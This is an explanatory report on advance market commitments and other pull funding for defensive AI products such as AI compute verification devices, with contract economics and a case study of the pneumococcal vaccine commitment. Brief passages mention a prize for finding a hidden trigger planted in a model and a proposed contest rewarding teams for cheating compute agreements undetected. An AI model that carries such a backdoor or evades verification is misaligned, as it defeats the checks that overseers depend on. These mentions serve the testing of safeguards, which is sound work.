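# Advance market commitments and other pull funding for defensive AI technology

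## Pull funding and why defensive AI products may lack buyers

Governments and charities usually pay for research in advance, through grants, whether or not it produces anything useful. This is push funding. Under pull funding, the funder promises money for a specified result and pays only when someone delivers it. The best-known form is the advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or that nobody yet makes at scale, or to subsidise other people's purchases of it, if it meets a set specification. Funders have used AMCs for vaccines and for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In recent years, a few writers have proposed them for products that would make artificial intelligence less dangerous: devices that check what a data centre is computing, chips that resist tampering, software that repairs security flaws, and sensors that detect new pathogens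 early.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a product of this kind. It is meant to let one country or company check another's claim about its AI computing (for example, that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones) without seeing the other side's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how part of such a system could work. Small devices called network taps sit on every wire between the data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any fingerprint, and the operator sends it to a sealed facility that checks it against the rules. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips combines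 such taps with recomputation, rerunning some of the work to see whether the results match.

It is unclear who would buy AI verification technology. Tom Milton, the head of Amodo, argues for it in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* and acknowledges his commercial interest, but he names no customer. He estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million, on technical verification research aimed at international agreements, and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the wider field at barely 50 people on an optimistic count. Milton's evidence of demand is a letter of 28 July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to buying them. Amodo also asks companies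 and governments which claims matter most to them, so the likely customers have not settled what they would be buying.

Lucid Computing, a fifteen-person firm in a neighbouring field, sells hardware-backed proof of where an AI model ran. It raised $13 million from investors in a seed round that closed on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Its likely customers have a need today, such as meeting a contract that keeps their data inside the European Union. It is not yet clear whether they will pay for proof or go on accepting a clause in the contract.

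### The terms

Push funding can take the form of computing as well as cash. Nvidia has pledged British AI safety laboratories $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The article mentions no requirement that the laboratories achieve particular results to receive it.

A prize, the simplest form of pull funding, pays a sum to whoever meets a stated goal. ZPrize, an industry-backed series of contests, paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs. IFP reports average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category.

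An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a named supplier's future output at an agreed price, paid on delivery. Companies buy ordinary AI computing through such contracts. CRN Asia's *NVIDIA and Firmus partner on AI infrastructure for Batam data center* reports that Firmus, which is developing a data centre campus on the Indonesian island of Batam, expects $25–30 billion from committed offtake agreements in six years.

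An AMC can be open to any firm whose product meets the specification. Because it pays for each unit sold, firms have a reason to build factories as well as prototypes. The standard example is the $1.5 billion that five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged for pneumococcal vaccines. Some writers use the term more loosely. In *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Ho and Taylor (2021) apply it to NASA's programme for private cargo rockets, which chose the firms and paid them at milestones during development.

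Defensive technology does more to reduce the chance or harm of attacks, accidents or misuse than to cause them. A sensor that detects unfamiliar pathogens in sewage clearly fits this definition, but an AI system that finds software flaws fits only if defenders get to use it before attackers do.

### Why the buyers are missing

Much of the benefit of a safety product goes to people who never pay for it. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and scaled back its safety campaign when it brought no competitive advantage. Seat belts at least protect the people who buy them, whereas a network tap in a data centre protects everyone except, perhaps, its owner, who pays for it and submits to the inspection. Arbel also describes an "appropriability problem" for sellers, in which a company pays to develop a better safety technique and publishes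 it, and its competitors then copy it for free.

The shortfall varies a good deal between products. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on AI-enabled attacks, predicts that individual organisations will adopt a defence on their own once it works and is cost-effective. Large technology companies can also spread a general defence cheaply, as they did with spam filters. Defences that someone must tailor to each attack are more likely to need outside backing. Companies already buy cyber security for their own networks, so the argument for a subsidy is weakest there. It is stronger for securing, say, the open-source code that thousands of firms rely on and none of them owns.

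Another cause is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm must spend £20 million to develop a verification device and then £1,000 to make each one. A government wants 10,000 of them and would pay up to £5,000 each. The devices are worth £50 million to the government and cost the firm £30 million, so at £4,000 each, both sides gain £10 million. But they negotiate the price after the firm has spent the £20 million, when any price above £1,000 is better for the firm than no sale. If the government offers £1,200, the firm accepts, recovers only £2 million of its development cost and loses £18 million. A firm that expects this will not develop the device.

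A phone maker with millions of customers has little reason to fear that buyers will force its price down after it has paid for development. The maker of a device for checking compliance with AI agreements might have two or three governments and a handful of AI companies to sell to, and a government can also compel a sale or set the price by law. An advance market commitment addresses this risk by fixing the price before the firm spends anything, and a grant does so by paying for development outright.

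The remaining cause is timing, because some products have no buyer until a treaty or a disaster creates one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. IFP draws the same lesson from the history of nuclear arms control. If they are right, governments will not sign an agreement until verification tools exist, but nobody has a reason to order the tools until governments sign. The US government got around this problem during the Cold War with push funding, through Project Vela, which its research agency ARPA ran to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

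Disasters create demand more reliably than treaties do, but the demand comes late. The United States guaranteed purchases of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, after the pandemic had begun. IFP argues that biological attacks can be deployed faster than defences such as sensors and medical countermeasures, which depend on factories and physical infrastructure. If so, an order placed after an outbreak would pay for protection against the next one.

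Some people close to the field doubt that demand is missing. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple find demand throughout the industry but little technology to meet it. AI developers want to make credible claims about their models without exposing their methods, data centres want to prove that they keep workloads confidential, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. This matters for the choice of funding because a promise to buy helps a firm that could make the product but fears that nobody will pay for it, and does little for a firm that does not yet know how to make it.

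For treaty-grade verification, both seem to be lacking. IFP judges that most of the promising technologies have no working prototype and are "too far from commercialization for industry to solve on its own". Ho and Taylor, who are enthusiastic about AMCs, think they suit fields where basic research is done, people understand the milestones, and several competitors are trying different routes. Milton counts fewer than a dozen verification projects worldwide, so the field is hard to describe that way. He asks the British government for a verification team, joint experiments and early rounds of grants, but not for a commitment to buy.

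### Protective technology first

The case for subsidising these products rests on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. He argued that people will probably invent most of what they can, so the order matters, and society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a similar idea in 2023 under the name defensive acceleration.

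*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites Buterin in recommending that governments give AI companies incentives to build defensive systems and provide access to them. This could give defenders a head start, because the strongest models are ahead of those anyone can obtain. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models are around eight months behind. If defenders use the strongest model in that interval to find and repair flaws, attackers who later get an equivalent model will find fewer left to exploit.

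Grants can also speed up a technology, but some of those who want defensive work to move faster like pull funding for practical reasons. OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a funder often knows what it wants but not who can make it, and that if it pays on delivery it doesn't have to guess. He adds that many current donors hold shares in AI companies. If those investments grow quickly, a dollar paid out in three years costs the donor much less than a dollar granted today, and he thinks this alone could more than double what the money buys. He concedes that the delay is hard on a small laboratory that has to pay its engineers in the meantime, and suggests combining pull funding with grants. He also admits that the winning work may have happened without the prize, a problem known as additionality.

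Arbel expects little support in Washington for mandates and prohibitions on AI. He recommends tax credits, preferential procurement and market guarantees partly because they don't require legislators to restrict American companies.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject defensive acceleration as a strategy because some technologies, above all biological weapons, look much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. IFP agrees with them about biology but concludes that the United States should start building defences now because they take so long to build. Barnett and Scher's argument is strong against relying on defensive products to make unrestricted AI development safe, but weaker against buying those products. Their own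 preferred policy, a halt that governments can enforce, would need the kind of verification tools that Amodo is trying to build.

### From vaccines to AI

Michael Kremer, a development economist who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, did the most to develop the AMC. Around 2000 he asked why drug companies neglected malaria and tuberculosis. The patients were poor, and once a vaccine existed, the governments and aid agencies buying it could be expected to push its price down to the cost of production, which is the hold-up problem again. Kremer proposed that donors make a binding commitment to a price in advance. A working group convened by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, turned this idea into a practical proposal, which the center published in 2005 as *Making Markets for Vaccines*. Donors made the pneumococcal pledge in 2007.

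The idea then spread beyond medicine. Frontier, a $925 million commitment to buy carbon removal, began in 2022. *How to start an advance market commitment* (Pinsent 2024), summarising an essay by Nan Ransohoff, reports that the world had spent only $30 million on carbon removal before that year, which is close to Milton's estimate for AI verification now. So a field's small size does not by itself rule out a promise to buy. However, AI verification does not yet have an obvious unit to pay for, as carbon removal did with the tonne of carbon dioxide.

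Ho and Taylor faced the same difficulty in 2021 when they proposed an AMC for quantum computers, whose specifications were also unsettled. They suggested that the government commit a total sum and let an industry consortium revise the specification as the technology advanced. This keeps the target worth meeting, but it also lets sellers help write it. In a parallel proposal for carbon capture, Ho and Taylor make guarding against capture by industry one of the consortium's duties.

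The idea entered AI policy discussions piecemeal. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites an explainer on vaccine AMCs. In June 2024 a commenter on Pinsent's post mentioned a group that was considering an AMC for "AI Safety" credits, and another proposal that year concerned chip security. OscarD's July 2026 post is more specific, suggesting an AMC for a set number of devices that would convert data centres so that they can run AI models but not train them.

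As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly announced an AMC for a defensive AI product. Britain has an AMC for AI chips, but it covers ordinary chips for running trained models. Nvidia also guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue on their chips and takes a share of what they earn above it, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026). For defensive AI, funders have so far paid out pull funding only as prizes. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and fix software flaws. On a smaller scale, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to whoever could work out the hidden trigger they had planted in a model.

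The other schemes are only proposals. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to launch prizes for verification, including a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about their computing and win money for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Cory Booker's office, outlines a bill that would have the National Science Foundation run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million, though not specifically for defence. Arbel's market guarantees would give priority in federal purchasing to companies that lead on safety. OscarD's AMC for converted data centres is the closest of these to the vaccine model, but it has no sponsor, price or quantity.

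## How an advance market commitment sets its price and quantity

An AMC for a product that nobody has yet invented begins as an open offer. In the design that the Center for Global Development's working group drew up in 2005, any firm that wants to try signs a framework agreement with the funder. The firm promises very little at this stage, but the funder promises that whoever delivers a qualifying product can sign a second contract, the guarantee agreement, which already contains the prices and quantities. If a product is nearly finished and the funder knows which firms could make it, the parties can go straight to the guarantee agreement.

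### The parts of the contract

The funder sets the target specification before anyone invests. *Design choices*, a chapter of the Center for Global Development's proposal, recommends specifying what a product must achieve and leaving the method to the developers. For example, a specification for a malaria vaccine should include a minimum duration of protection against severe malaria, but should not prescribe which stage of the parasite's life cycle the vaccine attacks. It should also cover practical matters such as dosage, storage and safety. For the pneumococcal commitment, WHO's *Target Product Profile for the Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines* required a vaccine to cover the strains behind at least 60% of invasive infections in the target region, a criterion that a laboratory can check.

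Firms will aim their research at the specification, so the funder cannot tighten it later. An independent committee may loosen it if a useful product narrowly misses a requirement. The companies that the working group consulted wanted fairly demanding requirements, which would give some assurance that governments would accept any product that met them.

The same committee rules on whether a product qualifies. The funder shouldn't decide this, because it saves money whenever it rejects a product. The working group wanted former industry staff, vaccine scientists, health experts and lawyers on the committee, with a budget that the funder could not use to influence them. Giving the committee its own capacity to evaluate vaccines would be extremely expensive, so it can rely on the World Health Organization's existing approval process. An AMC for AI verification devices would need an equivalent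 testing body, and it isn't obvious which organisation that would be.

Gavi, the international alliance that ran the pneumococcal programme, required manufacturers to accept that the judging committee's decisions were final and that it could reject a vaccine that met the conditions (*Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum*, 2011). These terms leave a firm with some of the risk that an AMC is supposed to remove.

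For each purchase, the buyer pays a base price and the funder adds a top-up payment to reach the guaranteed price. The working group decided against promising to buy a fixed quantity from each supplier, because the funder might then have to spend $3 billion on a vaccine that nobody wanted. A vaccine could meet every requirement and still go unused, perhaps because it had a medically harmless side effect that people found culturally unacceptable. If buyers have to put in some of their own money, the funder pays only for doses that somebody wants. To discourage sham sales, the Center for Global Development's model contract excludes purchases by drug companies, directly or through intermediaries, and requires suppliers to comply with American anti-bribery law.

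The quantity covered is the maximum number of units that earn the top-up, and multiplying it by the top-up per unit gives the size of the fund. The high price applies to the first units sold, so the firm recovers its investment early. The working group modelled a pessimistic scenario in which vaccination took 15 years to reach a steady level and then stayed 10 percentage points below the rate for a common childhood vaccine. The developer's revenue in that scenario was still worth $2.7 billion in 2004 dollars. If several firms qualify, they share the same maximum. A late entrant has to show that its product is better in some way, so that the subsidy does not reward copies. The working group suggested waiving this requirement for products that arrive within about a year of the first.

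After the subsidy runs out, the firm must keep selling at or below the tail price. The model contract sets this at a fixed amount per dose or a percentage of manufacturing cost (excluding research), whichever is lower. For about ten years after the subsidy ends, the firm must supply everything that eligible buyers need, but the funder no longer has to buy anything. In the pneumococcal programme, according to Gavi's *How it works*, manufacturers committed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. Under the model contract, a firm that fails to deliver must license its technology to the funder. The working group doubted that this would deter a firm that had already collected its full subsidy, and suggested adding financial penalties.

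The offer also needs an end date. The working group suggested that the funder could give ten years' notice if nobody had developed a vaccine after 20 years. The funder could withdraw earlier if the need had largely disappeared, for example because the burden of disease had fallen by more than 50% or 75%, but only if a large majority of the committee agreed, and the decision could be challenged in court. The pneumococcal offer was for a vaccine much closer to completion. Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), it would close by the end of 2020 unless the parties extended it.

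Thirty years looks far too long for AI hardware. Ho and Taylor recommend AMCs for results that are five to seven years away, and their plan for quantum computers would reset both the price and the specification every year. That brings back part of the hold-up problem, because the firm has already spent its money when the next year's price is discussed.

### When a firm will invest

A firm will start work only if it expects to get its money back on average. It pays for the research first, and if the research fails, it never has to build a factory. So the condition is:

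p × (M − K) ≥ R

R is the research cost, p is the chance of success, K is the cost of the factory, and M is the total margin (price minus production cost, summed over all units sold).

Suppose a device costs $20 million to develop and has a 25% chance of working. If it works, the firm needs a $10 million factory. Each unit then costs $2,000 to make, and buyers would pay $2,500 each for 20,000 units. Without a subsidy, the margin is $500 × 20,000, or $10 million. That covers the factory but none of the research, so the firm doesn't start the project.

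To justify spending $20 million on a one-in-four chance of success, the firm needs to make $80 million after paying for the factory, which means a total margin of $90 million, or $4,500 a unit. Buyers already provide $500 of this, so the top-up has to be $4,000 a unit and the fund $80 million. The funder pays only if the research succeeds, so its expected payout is 25% of $80 million, or $20 million.

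This equals the cost of the research, so on average the funder pays the same as it would for a grant that covered the whole cost. With the AMC, though, the firm loses the money in the three cases out of four where the device doesn't work. The calculation ignores the cost of waiting. If development takes five years and the firm's investors want a return of 15% a year, they need about $40 million back for the original $20 million, and the top-up has to rise to about $8,000.

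Now suppose that three firms try independently, each with a 25% chance of success. The successful firms split the sales equally, and each builds a $10 million factory. A successful firm has the market to itself 56% of the time, shares it with one rival 38% of the time, and shares it with both 6% of the time, so it gets 77% of the sales on average. For it to earn the same $90 million, the total margin must be about $117 million.

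| | One firm | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 25% | 58% |
| Total margin needed | $90 million | $117 million |
| Top-up per unit | $4,000 | about $5,340 |
| Size of the fund | $80 million | $107 million |
| Expected payout | $20 million | $62 million |

With three firms, the funder pays a third more when it gets a device, but it is more than twice as likely to get one. This advantage depends heavily on the firms trying different approaches. If all three use the same approach and succeed or fail together, each can expect only a third of the sales, so the margin needed is $270 million, and the chance of getting a device is still 25%.

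Economists disagree about how many suppliers to encourage, and some have changed their views. In their 2020 review, *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder note that Kremer's original proposal concentrated the reward on one supplier and relied on the tail price to protect buyers afterwards. The sponsors of the pneumococcal commitment wanted several suppliers, to hold down long-run prices and avoid interruptions in supply. When a product is still far from being developed, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first and may substantially increase the total cost.

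### Near targets and the size of the factory

The $4,000 top-up gives the firm a reason to do the research, but not necessarily to build a factory of the right size. For a near target, the factory is most of what the funder is paying for. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) produced the first formal model of this problem in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. All three served on the expert group that helped design the pneumococcal commitment, and their results support the group's recommendations, so they aren't neutral. But they set out their derivations in full, and the central result is simple enough to check by hand.

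In the model, the funder announces its terms, the firm spends money on research and a factory, and the two negotiate only after that. The firm gets a share β of the gains from trade, which is near 0 if the buyer has nearly all the bargaining power and near 1 if the firm does. Making a unit costs c, and the factory capacity to make it costs κ. If the funder owned the firm, the funder would add capacity until the last unit was worth only c + κ to it. A separate firm pays all of κ but gets only a share β of the return, so it stops earlier, when the last unit is worth c + κ/β to the funder.

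In the example above, c is $2,000 and κ is $500, since a $10 million factory makes 20,000 units. If the firm gets half the gains, it builds only enough capacity for buyers who value the device at $3,000 or more, although the device is worth making for anyone who values it at $2,500 or more. The hold-up problem can therefore lead a firm to make too little of a product or none at all.

A plain fund doesn't fix this. Suppose the funder sets aside $80 million and pays $4,000 on each unit until the money runs out. A factory that makes 10,000 units a year would empty the fund in two years, and one that makes 2,000 a year would take ten. The firm gets the whole $80 million either way, and it loses nothing by waiting if the fund earns interest. In the model, a fund of size F adds βF to the firm's profit whatever the size of the factory, so a monopoly supplier builds the same capacity as it would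 without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of competing firms, although they write in their introduction that intense competition would make a plain fund more effective.

A better design links the money to capacity. Under a supply commitment, the funder sets a target quantity, and a firm that commits to supply 30% of it can draw at most 30% of the fund. A bigger factory then earns more in total, rather than the same amount sooner. The pneumococcal programme adopted this rule, giving each firm a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its share of the 200 million doses needed each year. In the model, a supply commitment produces as much capacity as a permanent subsidy with the same size of fund, but the funder does not have to promise money for ever.

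The factory is still smaller than it should be, because the funder pays one rate for every unit of capacity and can save money by ordering less at a lower rate. A "forcing contract" avoids this by paying the subsidy only if the firm produces a specified quantity. In the model, this contract can achieve the ideal factory size, but the funder has to know what that size is. Paying for output is also safer than paying for the factory, since the firm could build a shabby factory and abandon it after collecting the money. Kremer and colleagues think the US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine, was close to a forcing contract.

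### Distant targets and the useless product

With a distant target, the firm first has to decide whether to do the research at all, which depends on the total it can expect to earn. A plain fund can get that research started if it is large enough, even though it adds no capacity for a near product. It won't lead the firm to build a factory of the right size, so a funder that also wants volume still needs a supply commitment.

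How large the fund must be depends on bargaining. In the model, the funder can still refuse to trade once the product is ready, so the firm keeps only its share β of the fund. If β is half, the funder in the example has to put up $160 million for the firm to get the $80 million it needs. A minimum base price, like the one in the model contract, should limit this loss, as should a rule letting the firm sell at the agreed terms without the funder's consent.

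A more awkward problem is that the funder has to write the specification years before it knows what the product will look like. A firm might find something cheap that satisfies the wording but is useless. Kremer and colleagues explain why the funder may accept it anyway. The money sits in an account that can only pay for this product, so the funder gets nothing back if it refuses. If it goes along with a sham purchase, it can negotiate with the firm to split the money. A firm that expects this gets as much from the fund for a useless product as for a useful one, so the fund gives it no reason to do the research.

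Even a tiny copayment is enough to make the buyer reject a useless product, as long as the buyer is separate from the funder and has no share in the fund. The firm then earns nothing unless it does the research. Kremer and colleagues call the copayment a "kill switch". They consider it much less important for near targets, because the funder can look at existing products and write the specification around the good ones.

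The copayment works as a kill switch for vaccines because the country that pays it also gets the protection, so it has a reason to refuse a bad vaccine. With some defensive AI products, the payer would not be the one protected. A data centre operator that has to install a device for checking its own computing gains little if the device works well, and might prefer one that misses things. Its willingness to pay would show only that the device was cheap and unobtrusive. The copayment would have to come from a buyer that relies on the results, such as a government checking another country's compliance. If the same government also ran the AMC, there would be no separate buyer to refuse a bad product.

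In their shorter paper, Kremer and colleagues suggest that distant targets may bring larger benefits overall, but they expect politics to favour near ones. A firm with a product close to market has more reason to lobby, including for a specification that suits its approach and excludes its rivals'. A politician who supports a distant target may have left office by the time it produces results. Kremer and colleagues propose launching several commitments together, some of which would produce results quickly.

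### How large to make the fund

According to the Center for Global Development's *Structure and arrangements*, the commitment should be large enough to make it worthwhile for firms to speed up their investment, but well below the value of the vaccine to society. The funder has to guess at the right size between those limits, because it doesn't know the firm's costs and may know even less about the chance of success.

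Small errors in the funder's estimates can decide whether the AMC works. In the one-firm example, the funder assumed that each unit would cost $2,000 to make. If the real cost is $3,000, the fund has to be $100 million. A firm that knows this will ignore an offer of $80 million, and the money will go unspent. If the real cost is $1,000, $60 million would have been enough, and the funder overpays by $20 million. Misjudging the chance of success has a similar effect, since the fund has to be $100 million if the chance is 20% and $50 million if it is 40%.

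Kremer and colleagues recall that their expert group interviewed industry participants and consultants at considerable expense and still found it difficult to narrow the range of plausible production costs. One remedy they analyse is to offer firms a choice of contracts, so that a firm's choice reveals its costs. But a low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs by choosing the contract meant for high-cost firms. To prevent this, the funder can let low-cost firms keep some extra profit, or it can shrink the quantity in the high-cost contract until a low-cost firm no longer wants it. Shrinking the quantity means that people go without the product whenever costs really are high. Extra profit is politically risky, because critics who learn the true figures afterwards can call it a giveaway.

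Distant targets may suffer less from this problem. If the firm doesn't yet know its production costs either, it has no private information about them to exploit, and Kremer and colleagues find that a distant target can sometimes be cheaper for the funder, even after paying for the research. However, their model assumes that research always succeeds once the firm pays for it. In the shorter paper, they acknowledge that researchers may know much more than the funder about the chance of success, which could cancel the advantage.

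There is a good argument for a funder to err on the side of paying too much. Kremer and colleagues compare the $3.50 that the pneumococcal programme offered for each dose with a price of $2.00. The lower price frees money for other health programmes but adds a risk that manufacturers will refuse. If the other programmes can add a year of healthy life for $1,638 (the average income per person in the countries concerned), the lower price is better only if it adds less than a 1.5% risk of refusal. If they can do it for $150, the lower price is worth an added risk of up to about 25%. The argument for paying too much is therefore much stronger when the product is worth far more than anything else the money could buy. Nobody has a comparable measure of value for a device that verifies AI computing, and a funder that doesn't know whether the device is worth $100 million or $1 billion has less reason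 to offer a high price.

Ho and Taylor suggest capping the profit margins of companies that receive AMC money, partly to avoid the appearance of crony capitalism. Such a cap would have to allow for failed attempts. In the one-firm example, a successful firm sells $130 million worth of devices after spending $20 million on research, $10 million on a factory and $40 million on production. Its $60 million profit looks excessive, but with its profit capped at $20 million, the firm would have faced a 25% chance of gaining $20 million and a 75% chance of losing $20 million, and would have stayed out.

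The funder can also start with a low offer and raise it if nobody responds. Some companies proposed this to the Center for Global Development's working group, which thought it could work like an auction and identify the producers with the lowest costs. The price would have to rise slowly, or firms would gain by holding out for a better offer. The working group left rising offers out of the initial contract because sponsors could add them later. They are less useful to a funder in a hurry, since each round without a response delays the product.

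## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and its results

In 2007, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcal disease killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The donors called the commitment a pilot, and one of its four formal objectives was to test whether an AMC works. One vaccine already existed, but it covered the strains common in rich countries. Vaccines for the strains found in poorer countries were in late-stage trials, so the commitment was for products already close to market.

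### The terms

The programme needed 200 million doses a year, so a firm that committed to supply 30 million a year for ten years earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The firm received this as a $3.50 top-up on its first doses, which sold for $7.00 before the price dropped to the $3.50 tail price. The $225 million covered the top-up on about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the contract. The subsidy averaged $0.75 a dose over all 300 million doses. The poorest countries paid $0.20 a dose, and Gavi paid the rest of the tail price from its general budget.

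The commitment also included some guaranteed orders, although the Center for Global Development's working group had advised against fixed quantities. According to Gavi's annual report for 2019, *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, the standard terms guaranteed purchases of 20%, 15% and 10% in the first three years of each contract.

The target product profile ruled out the older vaccine, which covered only seven strains. Gambia and Rwanda began vaccinating with donated doses of it in 2009, and both switched to a qualifying vaccine in 2011. Each new vaccine went first to WHO for its usual approval and then to Gavi's Independent Assessment Committee, whose members included specialists in public health, vaccine economics and contract law. WHO approved Pfizer's vaccine on 22 August 2010, and the committee accepted it the next day. The committee could also rule on changes to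 the long-term price.

### Suppliers, doses and prices

The legal agreements date from June 2009. That September UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which buys vaccines for Gavi, invited offers and received four. Only Pfizer and the British company GSK had files that WHO had accepted for review, and in March 2010 UNICEF signed provisional contracts with both that took effect automatically once the vaccines qualified. Nicaragua gave the first doses in December 2010.

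| Signed | Supplier | Doses per year | Tail price at signing | Share of the AMC fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
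| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

The last row's dose figure follows from the rule for dividing the fund, since $75 million is 5% of it.

UNICEF bought 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2012 and 164 million in 2016, the highest figure of the decade. GSK began supplying its full contracted amount in 2012 and Pfizer in 2013. The smaller quantities they provided before then fell short of demand, so some countries had to postpone their programmes. In 2012 UNICEF asked both firms to run at maximum capacity and bought about 10 million doses early, to have them ready for 2013.

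Prices fell slowly. Pfizer cut its tail price to $3.30 from 2014, but only after Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the doses under contract for 2013 to 2015. By 2019 Pfizer was charging $2.90 for doses in four-dose vials and GSK $3.05. Gavi estimated that these cuts would save $546 million over the life of the contracts.

Serum's vaccine received WHO approval in December 2019. *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2020) reprints the announcement of Serum's contract at $2.00 a dose, 43% below the original tail price. About $187 million remained in the fund after Serum's share. Usher (2020), in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*, reports that the donors withdrew all of this money two days after Serum signed and moved it to a new fund for Covid-19. Gavi did not expect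 any other manufacturer to have an approved vaccine before 2021 or 2022, and the offer was already due to lapse at the end of 2020.

The AMC ended in 2020. UNICEF bought 139 million doses that year, 14% fewer than in 2019, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). The supply contracts run until 2029, so their price caps still apply even though the subsidy has ended.

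### What the AMC caused

By 2018, 48% of children in the 73 eligible countries were receiving all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Coverage averaged 78% in the 57 countries that had introduced the vaccine before 2017. Gavi counted 184 million vaccinated children by the end of 2018 and expected the programme to have averted more than 700,000 deaths by 2020. The original goal was to avert seven million deaths by 2030.

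Kremer and colleagues also report that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. Pinsent credits the AMC with saving those lives and with speeding up both development and distribution by five years, and similar claims circulate widely. The paper by Kremer and colleagues does not support this. Its five-year figure refers only to how quickly poor countries caught up with the rest of the world, and they write that they "lack a valid counterfactual" for the programme as a whole. Without the AMC, the firms might have sold the same vaccines to Gavi a little later, or at a different price.

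To get some idea of the effect, Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's first introduction anywhere, they divide its coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide. A ratio of one means that Gavi countries have caught up with the world as a whole. The pneumococcal vaccine reached that ratio almost five years sooner than the rotavirus vaccine.

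They then estimate how many children would have missed out if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one. For each year, the calculation is:

missed children = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × worldwide pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries

As an invented example, if the ratios in one year are 0.8 and 0.3, worldwide coverage is 30% and Gavi countries have 80 million infants, the shortfall is 0.5 × 0.3 × 80 million, or 12 million children. The real figures give a total shortfall of 67 million children over nine years. Each child needs three doses, and a 2011 study implies that a dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life, so the loss is more than 12 million years of healthy life. By the paper's count, the programme had immunised about 143 million children by 2018, so the comparison implies that nearly half of them would not have been vaccinated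 without the faster rollout.

The rotavirus vaccine was a reasonable comparison, given the alternatives. Of the six vaccines that international agencies were introducing around that time, three were old products, and few rich countries used the yellow fever vaccine. The other alternative, the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, goes to older children, who are harder to reach. Kremer and colleagues expect that a comparison with HPV would have made the AMC look even better.

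The donors did not choose pneumococcal disease at random, which is a problem for comparing its vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine or any other. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), a French translation of the final independent evaluation, explains that they chose it partly because it killed so many children. The evaluators interviewed 71 experts and found that the burden of disease was also one of the main reasons governments adopted the vaccine, while few national officials knew much about the AMC. A vaccine for a disease that governments feared more would probably have spread faster than the rotavirus vaccine even without the AMC.

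In the evaluators' own comparison with three vaccines (rotavirus, HPV and Hib, a cause of childhood meningitis), the pneumococcal vaccine again spread fastest. They concluded that the AMC probably sped up adoption, mainly because more vaccine was available. An earlier evaluation by the Boston Consulting Group, in 2015, found pneumococcal coverage three to four times that of the Hib and rotavirus vaccines at the same stage. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, which summarises the 2015 evaluation, cautions that other programmes helped, including a separate Gavi initiative to speed up vaccine introductions, and that WHO had already strongly recommended the vaccine.

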